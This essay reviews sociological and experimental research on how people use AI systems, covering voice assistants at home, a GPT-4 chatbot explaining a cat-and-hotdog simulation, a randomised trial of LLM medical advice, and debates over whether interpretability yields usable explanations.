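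At one family dinner, Susan asks her family how to tell Alexa that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. The word "Alexa" activates the device, which starts reading out the list. She then tells it that she has bought everything, and it reads the list again. Carl, the children's father, waits for a gap in the reading and tells her a command to use. He leaves out "Alexa", so the device does not respond.

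In another home, Joanne starts to ask the device who sings "Wuthering Heights", but draws out the word "sings" and stops. Rob quietly supplies the title, and she repeats it more loudly, in time for the device to pick it up. Like Carl, Rob helps another person without giving the device a command.

Reeves and Porcheron use these recordings to criticise a theory, developed by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s, that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers although they know that computers are not people. They offer a different explanation of a party recording that seems to support the theory. Nikos tells Alexa to shut up, and Isabel tells Alexa that Nikos apologises for being so rude. Reeves and Porcheron point out that telling the device to shut up is a valid way to stop it. Isabel has been laughing at its choice of music, and they read her apology as a way of telling Nikos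 off in fun.

This is convincing about Isabel, whose apology would have had little point without Nikos there to hear it. But it doesn't refute Nass, who relied on experiments. A better test would compare how people speak to the device when they are alone and when they have company. If people were polite to it only in front of others, Reeves and Porcheron's explanation would look much stronger.

The device's mechanism explains part of what happened at the dinner, since its software responds to a particular word no matter whom the speaker is addressing. A better detector might have spared Susan the interruption. But explaining how Carl helped her also requires knowing that he timed and worded his advice for Susan while keeping it from the device.

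### A question about cats and hotdogs

In *Can AI explain AI?*, Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) recorded people using a chatbot built on GPT-4. The 77 participants saw a split screen. The left side showed Artemis, a simulation of cats trying to dodge falling hotdogs. Cats that were hit died, and the most successful cats produced the next generation. Participants could use sliders to change settings such as the number of cats. The right side showed the chatbot, Pythia, which had information about Artemis and instructions to explain it. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes to work out what was going on.

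In the following fragment, a married couple sit at the same computer, and the husband controls it.

| What happens | What it does in the exchange |
|---|---|
| The wife asks whether the AI plays for the hotdogs or the cats, and looks at her husband | She treats the simulation as a game in which the AI takes sides |
| He moves the cursor to the chat box and begins to type | He passes the question to Pythia instead of answering it |
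| She looks back at the simulation and says the hotdogs are starting to win, after what he did | She gives a reason for her question and connects the change with his actions |
| He erases his message and types "who do you want to be the winner?" | "You" makes Pythia the one that might take sides |
| She says she doesn't think this is the correct question | She objects to his version, and he does not answer her |
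| Both watch the screen until the reply appears, and go on looking at it for seven seconds | They treat the reply as worth waiting for |
| She reads out a part about cats that an AI controls, and concludes, "so AI plays for cats" | She uses the reply to answer her own question, not his |

Pythia's reply began with a statement that, as an AI, it had no preferences. The reply also described the aim as observing how the cats improved, not finding a winner. The wife skipped both points and used the phrase that answered her original question.

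Klowait and colleagues take her objection to mean that she thought there were limits on what one could ask Pythia. She may only have meant that her husband had changed the question, since asking which side an AI plays for is different from asking which side it wants to win. Conversation analysts would normally look at his next turn to see how he understood her, but he didn't reply, so the recording leaves both readings open.

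Her conclusion is fairly accurate about Artemis, which does control the cats and breed from the most successful. It would be wrong about Pythia, and Klowait and colleagues find no clear evidence that the couple distinguished the two. A complete account of GPT-4's activations might explain why the reply began with a disclaimer, but it could not explain why the disclaimer played no part in what the couple concluded. They interpreted the reply themselves, as Garfinkel's students did with their counsellor's random answers. Unlike those answers, Pythia's reply contained real information about the subject of the couple's question.

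Two other participants decided that the reset button locked in the slider settings, when it actually restored the defaults and restarted the simulation. They pressed it, moved the sliders and agreed that it now worked, before anything on the screen could have shown this. Klowait and colleagues argue that the designers' knowledge of the system should get no special status when analysing such an episode. That is right if the aim is to explain why the two pressed the button. But the participants were trying to find out how the simulation worked, and only someone who knew the code could say that they had got it wrong.

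Pythia usually took 10 to 30 seconds to reply and never wrote anything unprompted. One pair filled the wait by discussing the reset button and were slow to turn to the answer when it appeared. A person who took that long to answer a question would seem not to have heard, or to be reluctant. Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, found similar flexibility in video recordings of people using ChatGPT. Participants sometimes treated ChatGPT as a conversation partner and sometimes as a document that would still be there later, depending on how it fitted into the timing of what they were doing.

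*Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024) argues that ChatGPT relies on its users to repair trouble in conversation and that generating suitable text does not require understanding it. The cat fragment shows how much users can contribute. But people also repair one another's misunderstandings, so needing such help does not by itself show that a speaker understands nothing.

### A trial of medical advice

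*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The trial measured how often people get the wrong idea from a language model, which a few recordings cannot show.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden and severe headache, and agreed on which of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of the five responses, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

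The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

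| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

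The models' average success rate for naming conditions was 94.9% alone but only about 69% in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate for the conditions participants wrote down was at least 34 points lower still.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants gave more later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. As for the second loss, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7% were right, so they chose little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The scoring may also explain some of the gap, since a longer list is more likely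 to include a correct condition and participants named only 1.33 on average.

Ordinary behavioural evaluations would have missed the problem. The models mostly passed on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results in each scenario did not predict how well real people did.

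### What the gap leaves to the model's internals

Each model had the same weights whether it worked alone or with a participant, so the weights by themselves cannot explain why its success rate fell. As with the teams of AI agents, the organisation of the work had changed, because a participant now decided which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to believe.

The models still contributed to the result. Doctors question patients because patients often do not know which symptoms matter, and a model that questioned users well might have obtained the missing information. Whether a model asks such questions depends on its training and instructions. Bean and colleagues did not vary these, so the trial cannot show how much of the loss better questioning would have prevented.

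Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference between the messages may explain why the replies differed, though chance may also have played a part. But that difference doesn't explain why the other symptoms were not enough to prompt a warning. To find out, researchers could vary the symptoms one at a time, then use activation patching to trace which parts of the model produced the change in its reply.

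The trial has two main limitations. The participants were not ill, so they could not notice a symptom that the scenario did not mention, and they had less reason than a real patient to press for a clear answer. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether their users would do better too.

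### Explanations that people can act on

If people often cannot use a model's answers well, they may not be able to use its explanations well either. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that a system is explainable only to the extent that it gives people something they can act on. People should be able to check what the system is doing, predict what would change its output, and put things right with others when something goes wrong.

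They illustrate this with an invented clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should have their cases reviewed by a heart specialist the same day. The clinic uses a score:

s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause outside the heart)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient needs a score of at least 2.

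A nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG whose troponin result has not arrived. The score is 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the patient does not qualify for same-day review. When the troponin result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient qualifies. If a doctor asks why, the nurse can point to the ECG and the troponin. The nurse and doctor can also see that a normal troponin result would have left the score at 1.5.

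The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends a same-day review and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if the troponin result were normal and nothing else changed. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, but that it would probably still recommend a review. The staff cannot use that answer to predict or check its next recommendation.

Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a model to explain its outputs. Pafla and colleagues object that it takes experts, special tools and a lot of work, and explains only some outputs, so a nurse could not use it during a shift. They also object that researchers supply many of the concepts themselves, as when Lindsey and colleagues grouped Claude 3.5 Haiku's features by hand. They warn that researchers can then mistake their own categories for discoveries about the model.

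Their most ambitious objection is that what people want explained often exists only in what they do together. In another invented example, a waiting room has a ticket system, but the screen calls numbers 7, 9, 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays reasons for the order, such as worse symptoms, but the patients keep arguing. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be emergencies, and that the ticket order will resume at number 10. People sit down again. Her announcement gives them what they need to go on queueing, although it includes nothing about the assistant's internals.

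### Does this show that internal explanations are false?

The practical objection shows only that an explanation may be useless to some people. A pilot who smells smoke in the cockpit has no use for the chemistry of combustion, but the chemistry is still true, and it helps engineers choose materials for the aircraft. Similarly, an explanation that a nurse can't use may help a developer find out why a model ignores a symptom. Pafla and colleagues accept that experts can use such methods to find faults, and limit their claim to everyday use of open-ended chatbots.

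The objection about imposed concepts bears on whether an explanation is true, and the results from partly random autoencoders give it some support. But a researcher's label can be tested and found wrong. If activating the "California" features had not changed Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento, that would have been evidence against the explanation. People also have to choose the words for any explanation, including the clerk's.

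The waiting room example shows that an account of the assistant's internals could not explain what makes a group of people a queue, much as Coulter argued about murder and the movement of a finger. The internals may still explain why the assistant called number 31. The patients needed the clerk's announcement, but somebody responsible for the assistant might need to know whether it had called the right person.

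The clinic example is even less of an argument against looking inside. The chatbot's reasons are only more text from the model, and such text can misdescribe the computation, as Haiku's account of its addition did. The clinic's score works so well because the formula staff see is the whole mechanism behind the decision. If the clinic displayed the same formula beside the chatbot's recommendations but the chatbot did not use it, staff would find the formula just as easy to act on, but it would mislead them whenever it disagreed with the chatbot. Users therefore need an explanation that is both usable and true of the system.

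### Describing machines in human terms

The doctor in the clinic asks the chatbot for its reasons as she might ask a colleague. Some ethnomethodologists think describing AI in this way already causes confusion. Phillip Brooker, William Dutton and Michael Mair warned in 2019 against treating computational processes as if they were human minds. According to Mlynář and colleagues, the three instead examined chat transcripts and program code to describe what people and programs were actually doing.

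In a later paper, Mair, Brooker and others apply an idea from Harvey Sacks to AI. In 1963, Sacks imagined a "commentator machine" with two parts, one that does a job and one that describes aloud what the first is doing. An observer might try to judge whether the commentary is accurate. Sacks used the machine to question sociologists who treated people's descriptions of their own lives as commentary to correct, even though giving such descriptions is part of people's lives. For Mair and colleagues, saying that an AI system decides or understands is likewise part of the work of building, selling and using it, so they want to study such descriptions instead of adopting them.

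Haiku is almost a real commentator machine, since it adds by one method and describes another. This supports the advice not to adopt a system's description of itself. It also shows the limits of studying descriptions only as something people do, because researchers looked at the computation and found that Haiku's description was false.

The medical trial shows why the warning matters in practice. Saying that the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario is clumsier than saying that they knew what was wrong with the patients, but it would mislead fewer people. The shorter description suggests that anyone who consulted the models would get the benefit, when the score depended on researchers supplying the whole scenario. There is less reason to ban every human term, since saying that a chatbot answered a question would mislead few people.

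Stuart Reeves, co-author of the Echo study, has asked how far ethnomethodology and AI research can work together. He argued in 2017 that designers of voice interfaces face unresolved questions about what "conversation" means as well as engineering problems, and that findings about talk between people may not apply to talk with machines. In 2022 he wrote of "navigating incommensurability" between the fields. Fields are incommensurable if they lack a common standard for judging results. An engineer usually wants a change that improves a system on average, while an ethnomethodologist wants a description of one occasion that the people involved would recognise. Andy Crabtree has complained that ethnomethodologists who work with designers end up providing a service and have little influence on design. He favours what Garfinkel called hybrid studies, which are meant to contribute as much to the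 field under study as to sociology.

The two fields could work together on a problem raised by the medical trial without agreeing about what intelligence is. Bean and colleagues found that participants often did not adopt a correct suggestion, but their numbers do not show why. Conversation analysts could study recordings to see whether people overlooked the suggestion, misunderstood it or had a reason to reject it. Engineers could then change how the model presents its suggestions, and a second trial could measure whether more people chose the right one.
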